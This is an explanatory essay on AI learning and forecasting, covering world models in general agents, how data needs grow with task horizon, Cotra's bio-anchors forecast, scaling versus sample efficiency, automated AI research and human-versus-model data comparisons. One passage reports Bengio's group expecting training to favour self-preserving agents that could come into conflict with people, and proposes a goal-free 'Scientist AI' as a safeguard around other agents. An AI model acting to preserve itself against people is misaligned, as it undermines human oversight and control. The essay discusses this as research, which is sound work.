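| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its model must be. Even an agent that usually fails must have a good model if its goals are long enough.

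The model may still have large gaps. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the better agent's error at a depth of 101 can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent might do well at most goals yet know almost nothing about a rare accident. This fits the view in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that a world model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

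The theorem does not apply to purely short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent whose goals all concern the very next state can choose perfectly without knowing the probabilities of different outcomes. Suppose one button opens a door 60% of the time and another opens it 50% of the time. The first button is the better choice, and it still would be if the figures were 99% and 1%, so the agent needs to know only which button is better. Such an agent does not need a world model, though it might have one anyway.

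They also tested the method on agents in a small random world with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more data could handle deeper goals, and the error in the models extracted from them fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered accurate models on average.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that choose partly at random. A competent agent's random choices can still be used to estimate how its world behaves, although the estimate is less accurate and the agent must have more than half of the best possible chance of success. Randomness might have let agents succeed without a world model, because random methods sometimes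 solve a problem with less understanding than a fixed procedure needs. Cifuentes's example is a well-known randomized test for whether a number is prime, which relies on simpler mathematics than the fast deterministic test.

These results support only part of the case for long horizons. They show that an agent able to reach multi-step goals must also have the information it needs to predict consequences. Because they assume this ability, they can't show that a general intelligence must have it. Richens and colleagues add that the agent need not use this information to plan. Its training might have produced good responses to each goal that merely reflect how the world works.

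The goals in the proof are also unusual because they are bets on how often something will happen. It is unsurprising that an agent that wins such bets knows the odds. An agent could be good at running a shop or writing software but bad at these bets, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would probably lead to the same conclusion, but they leave identifying them to future work.

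If this argument is right, training an agent to handle many long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world those tasks take place in. Where nobody can learn such a model beforehand, the agent has to learn during the task, and it can't learn faster than the world responds.

### How data needs grow with the horizon

An agent that learns from a failed attempt only that it failed may need exponentially more attempts as the task gets longer. Agents that learn more from each attempt can do far better. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of attempts must still grow in proportion to the number of steps. Wang and colleagues disproved this for worlds small enough for an agent to keep a table of every state and action, where the number of attempts needs to grow only with powers of the logarithm of the number of steps. By their formula, going from 100 steps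 to 1,000 multiplies the number of attempts that always suffices by at most 3.4. They scale the rewards so that no attempt can earn more than 1 in total, which keeps long tasks from seeming harder just because they offer more reward.

Their algorithm needs less data because it reuses what it has already collected. It records what happened each time the agent took a given action in a given state. To evaluate a new strategy, it strings these records together into a simulated attempt, and it collects more data from the real world only if it is likely to run out of suitable records. The driver does much the same when she plans a new route from junctions she already knows.

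The number of states matters much more than the horizon. Multiplying the number of states by ten multiplies the main term in the formula by at least 100,000. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other methods depend less on the number of states, but any method that uses a table is useless for a task like running a company, where hardly any situation occurs twice. The agent also has to visit the useful states. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which addresses the same problem, identifies this need to explore as the main reason RL is hard.

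In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured the effect of horizon length in an experiment at OpenAI. At each step, a neural network received a handwritten digit and got a reward of 1 for labelling it correctly. Its labels had no effect on later digits, so the task required no foresight. They lengthened the horizon artificially by training the network as if earlier labels might also have contributed to each reward. An agent faces the same difficulty in a real long task, because it can't easily tell which of its many actions led to a good result.

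They varied the horizon from 1 to 256 steps and counted how many labels the network had to give before it was right 99% of the time. The number followed a straight line,

labels needed ≈ a + b × horizon

where a and b depend on the network's size and the level of accuracy. Their explanation is that the network's learning signal contains noise from the task itself, which gives a, and noise from crediting the wrong labels, which grows with the horizon. Averaging out twice as much noise takes twice as much data. The line fitted less well for large networks and short horizons, where the number of labels sometimes fell as the horizon grew. The experiment also leaves out exploration, since the network learned after every label whether it was right.

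Hilton and colleagues measured experience in single steps, while Wang and colleagues measured it in whole attempts. If each attempt has ten times as many steps, an agent that needs only slightly more attempts still needs over ten times as many steps in total. Both results suggest that total experience can grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, at least in simple settings. That is far slower than exponential growth, but it still means a lot of experience if each attempt takes a month.

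*Elastic Horizon* (2026) applies the finding of Hilton and colleagues to language models that act over many turns and receive a single reward at the end if they succeed. It cites the finding to support adjusting the number of turns allowed in training to what the model can currently handle, instead of always allowing the maximum.

### Cotra's effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the horizon into a forecast of how much computing power it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates it as

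training computation = F × H × KP^α

F is the amount of computation the model does in a subjective second, meaning a second of work at human speed. KP^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters, where K and α are constants. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each data point. It is roughly how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether it is better than a similar model. In next-token prediction, one token is enough. At the other extreme, a single data point could last several years, according to a summary of the forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI.

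Cotra considered every value of H from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so choosing a year instead of a second multiplies the estimate by that much. She also estimated the cost of training a small model to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, or $200 million at an optimistic price for 2020. With a horizon of one second, the same formula would give about $56,000.

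She expected a long horizon mainly because of sample efficiency. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and doubted that researchers could design such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. Instead, they might train a model that develops its own way of learning. Evolution seems to have done this with animals, but it may have taken a generation, often months or years, to show which of two animals learned better. If training a model works the same way, each data point could take that long. On this view, a model needs to learn efficiently to plan long tasks, and may need long training tasks to become an efficient learner.

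Cotra also gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter:

- **People can reward early steps.** Small children mostly seek immediate approval, but parents can use it to teach them to brush their teeth, which pays off years later.
- **A model can combine short steps.** If it learns to make single steps of reasoning well, it can string many of them together into a long plan, and then learn to reach the same conclusion directly.
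- **Short tasks can teach a general method.** A model that has really learned the rules of addition can add numbers longer than any it saw in training.
- **The long-term part of a skill may be simple.** Suppose an agent has to learn to control a complicated body and also to keep walking left for 10,000 steps to earn a reward. Walking is hard to learn but gives quick feedback, while "keep going left" is a simple rule. If 999,000 of the agent's parameters handle walking and 1,000 handle the direction, Cotra's suggested average gives an effective horizon of about 11 steps instead of 10,000.

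By Cotra's account, a typical game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five became strong at it with a horizon of only about two minutes. It was so good in fast combat that its mediocre overall strategy was enough to beat people. This shows that an agent can do well at a long task with a short horizon, though OpenAI Five did so only because combat skill could make up for weak long-term strategy.

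Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated how quickly effective computing power would grow each year. That error affects estimates of how soon developers could afford a given amount of training, but it provides little evidence about which horizon length is right. But METR has found that language models can complete hours-long software tasks, which suggests that much of the skill can come from training on shorter horizons, since so much of these models' training consists of predicting single tokens.

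### Systems that predict without pursuing goals

Some researchers reject the idea that a highly intelligent system has to be an agent with long-term goals. Eric Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that tries to maximize something. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes general intelligence as a growing collection of services that perform tasks. Sotala (2020) defines such a service as a system that produces a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. A superhuman translation system would count, even though it would need extensive knowledge of history, science and engineering. The collection could include agents but wouldn't have to, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Comprehensive AI Services*.

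In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a related proposal for a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would have a world model that produces theories about the causes of events and an inference machine that answers questions from those theories. The group wants to avoid building agents because it expects training to favour agents that preserve themselves, which could bring powerful ones into conflict with people. Among other uses, it suggests Scientist AI as a safeguard around other AI agents. To do that well, the system would presumably have to predict the distant effects of an agent's plans.

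These proposals distinguish two meanings of "long-term planning". The first is the ability to plan when asked. A navigation app can plan a ten-hour drive, but it does nothing until someone enters a destination. The second is a standing disposition to act on long-term goals, like that of a person who spends decades building a business and looks for ways to expand it without being asked.

The argument from delayed payoffs supports only the claim that a general intelligence must be able to plan by long-term consequences. A farmer who asks a system whether to plant an orchard needs it to predict that years of cost will bring a profitable harvest, but the system can do this without having a goal of its own. The agents in the Richens theorem are also given many different goals from outside, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to have a lasting goal of their own.

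Scientist AI would not be generally intelligent if that means reaching goals in many environments, because it would only answer questions. But a person or a simple program could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to bring about some outcome and carrying out the answer. Richens and colleagues argue more generally that an accurate world model contains enough information to find good actions for any clearly defined goal without further data from the world, though the search might take a lot of computing power.

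A system that only predicts also depends on others for new data. If its theories can't settle a question, someone has to decide which experiments to run, perhaps over several years, and that decision requires planning far ahead. The system could recommend a series of experiments and leave people to carry them out. It would then need the ability to plan, but not a disposition to choose its own actions by their long-term consequences.

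The distinction is less clear when a system has to carry out a long task itself. Besides starting with a good plan, a system that manages a building project for a year has to keep working towards the goal, accept delays and costs, and change the plan when a supplier fails. For that year it behaves much like an agent with a long-term goal, but the goal comes from the client, and the system needs no goal of its own once the building is finished.

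## The case that scale can do without human-like learning

A client who hires a system to manage a building project wants the building finished, and has little reason to ask how many examples the system needed to learn the job. Some of the people who build language models think about general intelligence in much the same way. They accept that models learn from far more data than people do, but expect larger models and broader training to make up for it. Their position combines three claims, any of which could be true if the others were false:

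- Scale improves learning itself, so a model that has trained on more tasks needs less data for the next one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, expects this, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen has defended a similar view.
- Wide enough training leaves little that is new to the model. Amodei thinks this may be enough to make models better than people at everything.
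- Inefficient learning is affordable because many copies of a model share its cost. Patel accepts this for common office tasks, but not for every job.

### The bitter lesson

Arguments for this position usually start from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The program that defeated Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

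Sutton thinks researchers build human knowledge into their systems because they plan for the computing power they have. That power hardly changes during a single project, so adding knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to switch to methods that could use the extra computation. He recommends search and learning, which seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

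But his history is mainly about computation rather than data. A Go program is given the rules, so it can use extra computation to generate as many practice games as it needs. Nobody can generate years of experience running a company that way, so the lesson is a weaker guide to such skills.

Critics of language models can also appeal to the essay. Sutton wants agents that "can discover like we can" and warns against building in what people have already discovered. Developers who pay experts to write examples for each skill are arguably doing what he warned against. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* compares this practice to the era of expert systems, when companies paid experts to turn their thinking directly into code.

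In the comments on Patel's essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast, a reader whom Patel addresses as Nathan says he thinks Patel is the one ignoring the lesson. Nathan compares the concern with sample efficiency to a career spent correcting weaknesses instead of using strengths. He says that matching the brain might take $100 trillion of research, while existing methods will produce transformative models anyway. Patel agrees that companies should keep scaling, but says that comparing models with people shows what the models still lack. Nathan may be right about what developers should work on, but that wouldn't settle what general intelligence requires.

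### Whether scale improves learning

In 2017, Amodei set out a view similar to Sutton's in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In the document, he argued that clever new methods matter much less than seven other things, among them computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training and a training goal that keeps working at any scale.

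Amodei's main evidence is the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text and did not generalize well to other kinds. GPT-2 trained on a broad collection of web pages and began to generalize. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern by, in effect, fitting a line to the numbers. The fit was imperfect, but the model had never seen that exact problem.

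He expects RL to follow the same course as developers move from math contests to code and then to many other tasks. He also reports that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each further gain of the same size requires roughly doubling the training time. This trend shows that more training makes a model better, but not that the model learns the next skill from less data.

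Branwen relied on evidence closer to that claim. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in 2024, he called OpenAI's GPT-3 the crucial test of scaling and said that a chart of how well it learned from a few examples in its prompt had convinced him. He thinks there is "no general master algorithm" behind intelligence. In his view, a brain or a network searches through many small programs, keeps those that solve particular problems, and recombines them to solve new ones. More computation allows a longer search. If he is right, people may have no special method of learning that models lack. But Branwen was not sure whether language models are more or less sample-efficient than people, and said that he argued one side one day and the other the next.

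Amodei grants that language models and people differ in sample efficiency, and calls this a puzzle, but one that probably doesn't matter. People start with a prior from evolution and language models do not, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime. He places in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. On this view, some of a model's training data makes up for the prior that people get from evolution.

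That might explain the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but not why a pretrained model still needs so many expert examples for each added skill. Patel asked why companies build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces for practice, to teach models to use programs such as Slack if the models can learn as they go. He had argued in his December 2025 essay that this approach is doomed if a human-like learner is close. Amodei replied that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalize, as GPT-2 did, and isn't trying to cover every skill.

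If so, each added skill should take less work than the last. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, sees no convincing sign of this. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, which describes an engineer spending a week on an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. This is one supplier's account rather than a measurement, and developers may have better unpublished results. Patel adds that under published scaling laws, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

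### Whether wide training leaves anything new

A model might not need to learn like a person if it had already learned enough. Amodei says of the skills models acquire in training, "once you learn all those skills, you have them". To make up for what training missed, a model can read a million tokens in its prompt, which would take a person days or weeks. He thinks these two abilities may be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", even without continual learning. Anthropic is still working on continual learning, and in February 2026 he thought there was a good chance it would be solved within a year or two.

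His main doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Many of these tasks also take a long time, so the doubt applies to planning as well as learning. Branwen thought that if people kept any advantage over AI, it would be in long-term strategy. He expected AI-run firms to make choices that each looked justifiable but didn't work out in the long run.

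Patel tested Amodei's claim against the work of his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He said language models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he can't help them improve as he would an employee. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable model could read the earlier interviews, the audience's reactions and the history of edits, and ask the staff questions. He added that engineers who use Claude for programming rarely complain that it hasn't spent a year at the company.

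Patel thinks programming is unusual because the code records much of what a new employee has to learn. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it shows that reading can replace months on the job. Both points seem right for programming, but Amodei's answer applies only to knowledge that someone has written down or can explain. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each plays once and leaves notes for the next, who starts with only those notes. Better notes would help, but no student would get the practice that playing requires.

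In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel argues that whether sample efficiency matters depends on the job. Much of what accountants, analysts and software engineers do is common to thousands of workplaces, so developers can train models on it in advance. He takes the revenue of AI companies as a sign that this is worth an enormous amount. He thinks other work, which also includes software engineering, brings problems every day that are unlike anything in the training data. He would therefore bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

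He could win that bet even if he is wrong about learning. Cheaper software could lead companies to order much more of it, so they might need more engineers even if models did most of the work on each project. Patel expects AI to raise demand for engineers by making them more useful. Amodei agrees that models could do all of today's programming tasks without putting engineers out of work, because the engineers could move to higher-level tasks. But he expects demand for engineers to fall by 90% eventually.

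### Sharing the cost of learning

Patel imagines a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would be near retirement when they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A model that learns just as inefficiently can still be worth training, because developers spread the cost of training it over billions of sessions.

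Suppose a skill takes a person 1,000 hours to learn and a model 1,000,000. Once the model has learned it, developers can copy the result, so

training hours per copy = total training hours / number of copies

| Copies that use the skill | Training hours per copy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1 |

Spread over 100,000 copies, the model's practice comes to 10 hours per copy, a hundredth of the 1,000 hours each person needs. The hours per copy and per person are equal at 1,000 copies, because the model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person. If it needed a million times as much, they would be equal at a million copies.

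This assumes that an hour of training costs the same for both. An hour in a simulator may cost almost nothing, while an hour on a real production line may cost more than the trainee's wages.

The argument fails for skills with few users. If a model needs a million hours to learn the quirks of one factory's machines and only 20 copies use that skill, the training comes to 50,000 hours per copy. Training 20 people would take fewer hours.

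It also fails if the skill goes out of date too soon. If the million hours have to come from 100 machines running day and night, collecting them takes almost 14 months. If the skill changes completely every year, the model will never be ready in time. A person who practises for 40 hours a week is ready in about six months and can use the skill for the other six.

More machines would shorten the time needed to gather experience if they could simulate it. With 10,000 simulators running in parallel, a million hours of experience would take about four days. But a million hours of real negotiation would take at least a million hours of other people's time, and running extra copies of the system can't shorten a project that takes a month.

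Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9–10 billion during 2025. That is good evidence that customers will pay for models that learned inefficiently. It doesn't show that the revenue from each skill covers its cost, because a few widely used skills such as programming may account for much of the total.

### The indirect route through AI research

According to Patel, AI companies have another plan for jobs they can't train for in advance. They want to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. One reader of his essay called the plan circular because it relies on systems without human-like learning to discover human-like learning. Another replied that this makes the search inefficient but doesn't make the plan contradictory. Evolution supports the reply, since it was a very slow search that still produced people who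 learn quickly.

AI research may also suit inefficient learners unusually well. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this case to Patel in the August 2026 interview *Ryan Greenblatt*. A model can practise by training small networks on eight chips, and developers can automatically measure whether the networks reach a given error faster than before. Partial progress is visible, unlike in many mathematical proofs, and separate improvements usually add together.

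Patel objected that the most valuable research introduces new ways of thinking. Someone had to think of scaling laws before anyone could test them, and the benefits took much longer to show. Greenblatt thinks machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does, and more on good judgment about experiments. He expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, followed by four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. Patel remained sceptical on some points but thought Greenblatt had made a good case that such a speedup is plausible. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, also expects AI research to become fully automated. In *Automating AI Research*, he calls this a reluctant view because the implications are so large.

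Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether a shortage of data would block this route. Its argument has four main steps:

1. AI systems match human researchers at AI research, although they still need far more data than people to learn something new.
2. They speed up AI progress inside a data centre. An earlier Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for dramatic gains that come from better software on existing hardware.
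3. They find a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person's.
4. Developers collect data from real jobs, and systems that use the new method learn those jobs quickly.

Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the first step, because little of the existing data shows good research judgment and RL still seems to generalize poorly. It is more confident about the second step, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

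The third step depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-learning algorithm, can learn either game. The transformer, the type of network behind language models, began as a design for text but also works for images, audio and robot control. Forethought therefore expects that a learning method AI systems develop on digital tasks will also work on other kinds of task. Developers could check this by refining such a method on math and code, then testing it on accounting software or an online game.

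These examples support only part of the claim. AlphaZero learned each game from an enormous amount of simulated play, and transformers usually need a lot of data in each new field. So an algorithm can work in a new field and still need a lot of data there. Human learning is a better example, since people can learn fields as recent as string theory, but it is a single case and evolved in the physical world.

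Until the automated researchers find an efficient learning method, they face what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. When AI systems invent a replacement, no such writing will exist. The next model will still learn inefficiently, so a few papers by the inventors won't be enough to teach it. The systems may therefore become worse than human researchers at using their own inventions, unless they generate a huge and varied set of examples or improve how they learn.

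Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If the tax adds 50% to each, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still faster than the last. But this assumes the percentage stays the same. If later inventions were further from anything people had written about, and the tax rose to 200% for the second advance and 500% for the third, each advance would take 18 months. Forethought answers that better learning methods would eventually remove the tax, so the timing of the third step is crucial.

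Forethought also expects data to become harder to improve once models surpass the best human experts, because the models will have no one better to copy. It would still be surprised if these problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion. For the final step, it calculates that 1,000 people in each job could produce about 300 years of experience per job by recording their work for four months. Many companies might refuse to share such data, but Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

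### Skills that need practice in the world

Reed thinks this route would produce systems that do well on tests and badly elsewhere. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He argues that most skills require practice, and that AI companies lack the data for it. Better sample efficiency can't help if there is no relevant data.

The internet contains plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work. Reed compares training a model on writing about other jobs to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. He says a model can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion without having learned to win the game.

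He thinks simulations don't solve the problem because researchers in a data centre can't tell whether a simulation is accurate for a skill they don't yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on one popular test. Business skills pose a further obstacle because customers may not reveal their preferences until someone offers them the product, so the data don't exist before then.

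This is a good argument against the idea that a system could become superhuman at everything without leaving the data centre. It is weaker against the case for an efficient learner that practises after it leaves, as a new employee starts with no experience of the company and learns from the first weeks of work. Reed replies that researchers would need varied real problems to tell which learning method was best. Forethought's proposed tests on unfamiliar software would provide some, though not the physical or commercial problems that concern him most. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and neither side has tested the kind of learning method they are arguing about.

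Both sides agree that systems will need data from real work, so much of their disagreement is about how long that data takes to collect. Forethought's 300 years of recordings would cover many short tasks, but no recording would follow a project for longer than four months. A system could train on the early stages of some projects and the late stages of others, but it would have to infer how they connect. For skills such as building a company, results might take years, as they do for people.

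### What would refute each claim

The claim that scale improves learning would be wrong if developers kept training larger models on more tasks and the models still needed as much data to learn skills of similar difficulty that were absent from earlier training. Rising test scores wouldn't show otherwise, because they could come entirely from extra data.

Months of work in real jobs would test whether broadly trained models encounter little that is new to them. In February 2026, Amodei gave roughly even odds that within one to three years Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked with him for six months. If that took longer, it would count only slightly against Amodei's view. The evidence against it would be much stronger if models with access to all the written records kept falling behind experienced people in many different jobs because those people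 had learned something the records left out.

The arithmetic of cost-sharing is sound, so to refute the claim that inefficient learning is affordable, someone would have to show that a large share of work depends on skills that have too few users, change too fast or need too much real experience to repay the cost of training. One sign of this would be spending on expert data that rose faster than revenue from the skills it added. A single factory using 20 copies of a model doesn't matter much, but millions of workplaces with their own unusual machines and customers would.

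## How large the gap between people and language models is

In the cost-sharing example, a model needed 1,000 times as much practice as a person. Estimates of the real ratio range from less than one to a million, mostly because people count different things.

### The headline figure

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by the age of 18. He assumes about 2,000 words an hour. Someone who is awake 16 hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours by that age, which makes 210 million words. That is closer to 280 million tokens, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

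He sets this against tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for a leading model, and calls the difference close to a million-fold.

| Tokens in training | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 15 trillion (Meta's Llama 3.1) | 75,000 |
| 40 trillion (Meta's Llama 4 Scout) | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

A million-fold gap is therefore the upper end of the range. The figures for the two Meta models come from Samuel Knoche, who argued on the forum LessWrong in 2026 that most of the gap disappears on closer inspection.

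The number of words a person hears is also uncertain. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, said on a Stanford Engineering podcast that a 16-month-old has probably heard 15 million words, while OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 500 billion. That is a ratio of about 33,000 to 1. At Patel's rate, a 12-year-old would have heard about 140 million words. But Knoche cites recordings of children under four which suggest that they hear only a few million words a year from adults, which would add up to tens of millions by age 12. The lower count would make the ratio a few times larger.

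A more serious problem is that the ratio doesn't hold skill constant. A leading model can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages, which no 18-year-old can do, but it may be worse than an 18-year-old at other things. Developers also chose how much text to use. Text was cheap and more of it made models better, so they had little reason to find out how little would be enough. The ratio measures how much data the models used, not how much they would need to match an 18-year-old.

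### Driving, robots and StarCraft

Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's childhood. A rough calculation can check this. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so the 20 hours of driving practice add almost nothing. Knoche reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves on public roads, and that Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. The table assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

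| | Hours on the road | Multiple of 20 hours | Multiple of 93,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 70 |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million | 3,600 |

Tesla's total falls within Patel's range, and Waymo's falls well below it. Neither total is a count of training data, because Tesla may not train on every mile and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Each billion simulated miles would add about 360 to Waymo's multiple. In the table, including the sixteen years shrinks the ratio by a factor of nearly 5,000, so the ratio depends far more on whether those years are included than on which company is used.

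Patel's example from robotics is weaker. He writes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended work. But the person already knows how to do a task such as folding a shirt and has to learn only the controls, while the robot has to learn both.

For the StarCraft II system AlphaStar, the usual figures are partly reconstructions. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar first trained on 971,000 games between people. At about ten minutes a game, this comes to 18.5 years of play. AlphaStar then played against versions of itself, and DeepMind did not state the total, so Knoche worked it out from the published settings:

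12 training setups × 25,000 new steps per second × 0.369 seconds of game per step × 44 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds

That is about 13,300 years. The 25,000 is his interpretation of a reported 50,000 steps per second, each of which the system used twice. He says a person can become competitive in well under a year, which suggests a ratio of more than 13,000. However, AlphaStar reached the game's top league, which is a higher standard than being competitive. The person has also usually played other games and already knows what a soldier, a mine and a wall are for.

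### What the senses add

Words are a small part of what a child takes in, so a fair count might include everything the child sees. In 2024, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, estimated this amount for the first four years of life by multiplying two million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second per fibre and by 16,000 waking hours. The result is about 1.15 million gigabytes, 57 times as much as the text in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Extending his figures to age 12 gives about 170 times as much data as the corpus.

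Knoche thinks LeCun's estimate is much too high. Measurements of guinea pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 *bits* per second on average, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so he counts the second eye as adding only 20%.

| By age 12 | LeCun's figures | Knoche's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres, after allowing for overlap | 2 million | 1.2 million |
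| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Waking seconds | 173 million | 200 million |
| Total from the eyes, in bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Text corpus, in tokens | 10 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Bits per token | 16 | 4 |
| Total text, in bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Eyes compared with text | about 170 times | about 15 times |

Knoche uses a larger corpus but counts the information in each token rather than its size on disk, and these two changes cancel out. The whole drop from 170 to 15 therefore comes from his lower figure for the data from the eyes. If he had counted the text by its size on disk, the ratio would be about 4.

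Even on the corrected figures, a 12-year-old has taken in more bits than a language model's training text contains. But as Knoche acknowledges, the comparison removes most of the repetition from text and leaves much of it in vision. At 12 million bits per second, an hour of looking around a familiar bedroom counts for as much as 11 billion tokens of text, about 40 times all the language a person encounters by age 18, although nobody learns that much in that hour.

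Patel counts in tokens instead and puts all the sensory data of a childhood at tens to hundreds of billions, but he doesn't explain the conversion. A total of 10 to 100 billion would be 26 to 260 tokens per waking second, and a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens would still have 100 to 10,000 times as much data as the child. So a child has either more data than a language model or far less, depending on how much of vision is worth counting.

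If the volume of visual data explained human learning, people blind from birth should learn far more slowly. Patel replies to the sensory objection that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Branwen's website, makes a weaker claim. It describes deaf and blind people as much worse at language tasks but says their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

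How much this proves depends on how much data the other senses supply. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, told Knoche from memory that vision makes up more than 99% of the total. If so, a blind 12-year-old has received less than a sixth as many bits as the text corpus contains. Knoche had guessed that the other senses might double the total, in which case a blind child would still have received far more data than the model. This is a good reply to the idea that children learn quickly because they see so much. But blind children still touch objects, move about and talk with people, so it leaves open whether children need some physical and social experience. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no measurements, and a child of signing parents may see as much conversation as other children hear.

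Researchers have also trained models on what a child sees and hears. A study led by Wai Keen Vong at New York University, and covered by Scientific American, used video and speech recorded from a single baby's point of view. The model learned to recognise simple objects such as a ball. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* describes a 2026 test called EgoBabyVLM, which uses about 1,000 hours of video from cameras on the heads of babies and toddlers. Advanced models fell short when they had to work from this messy footage instead of tidy collections of images. The researchers, including Frank, took this as a sign that babies learn by different mechanisms.

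But 1,000 hours of footage is only a sixteenth of the time LeCun estimates a child is awake in its first four years. The footage also leaves out touch, and a model can't reach for an object to find out what happens. So although current methods learn little from such data in these experiments, children may still learn a lot from theirs.

### What evolution adds

Amodei suggests that pretraining partly makes up for the prior that people get from evolution. If so, counting only the data a person takes in after birth leaves out much of the data behind human learning.

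Patel replies that the genome is too small. He puts it at three gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller, at about 750 megabytes. It has about three billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. That is about 17,000 synapses for every bit of genome, so a child can't inherit a trained network the way a copy of Claude has the original's parameters.

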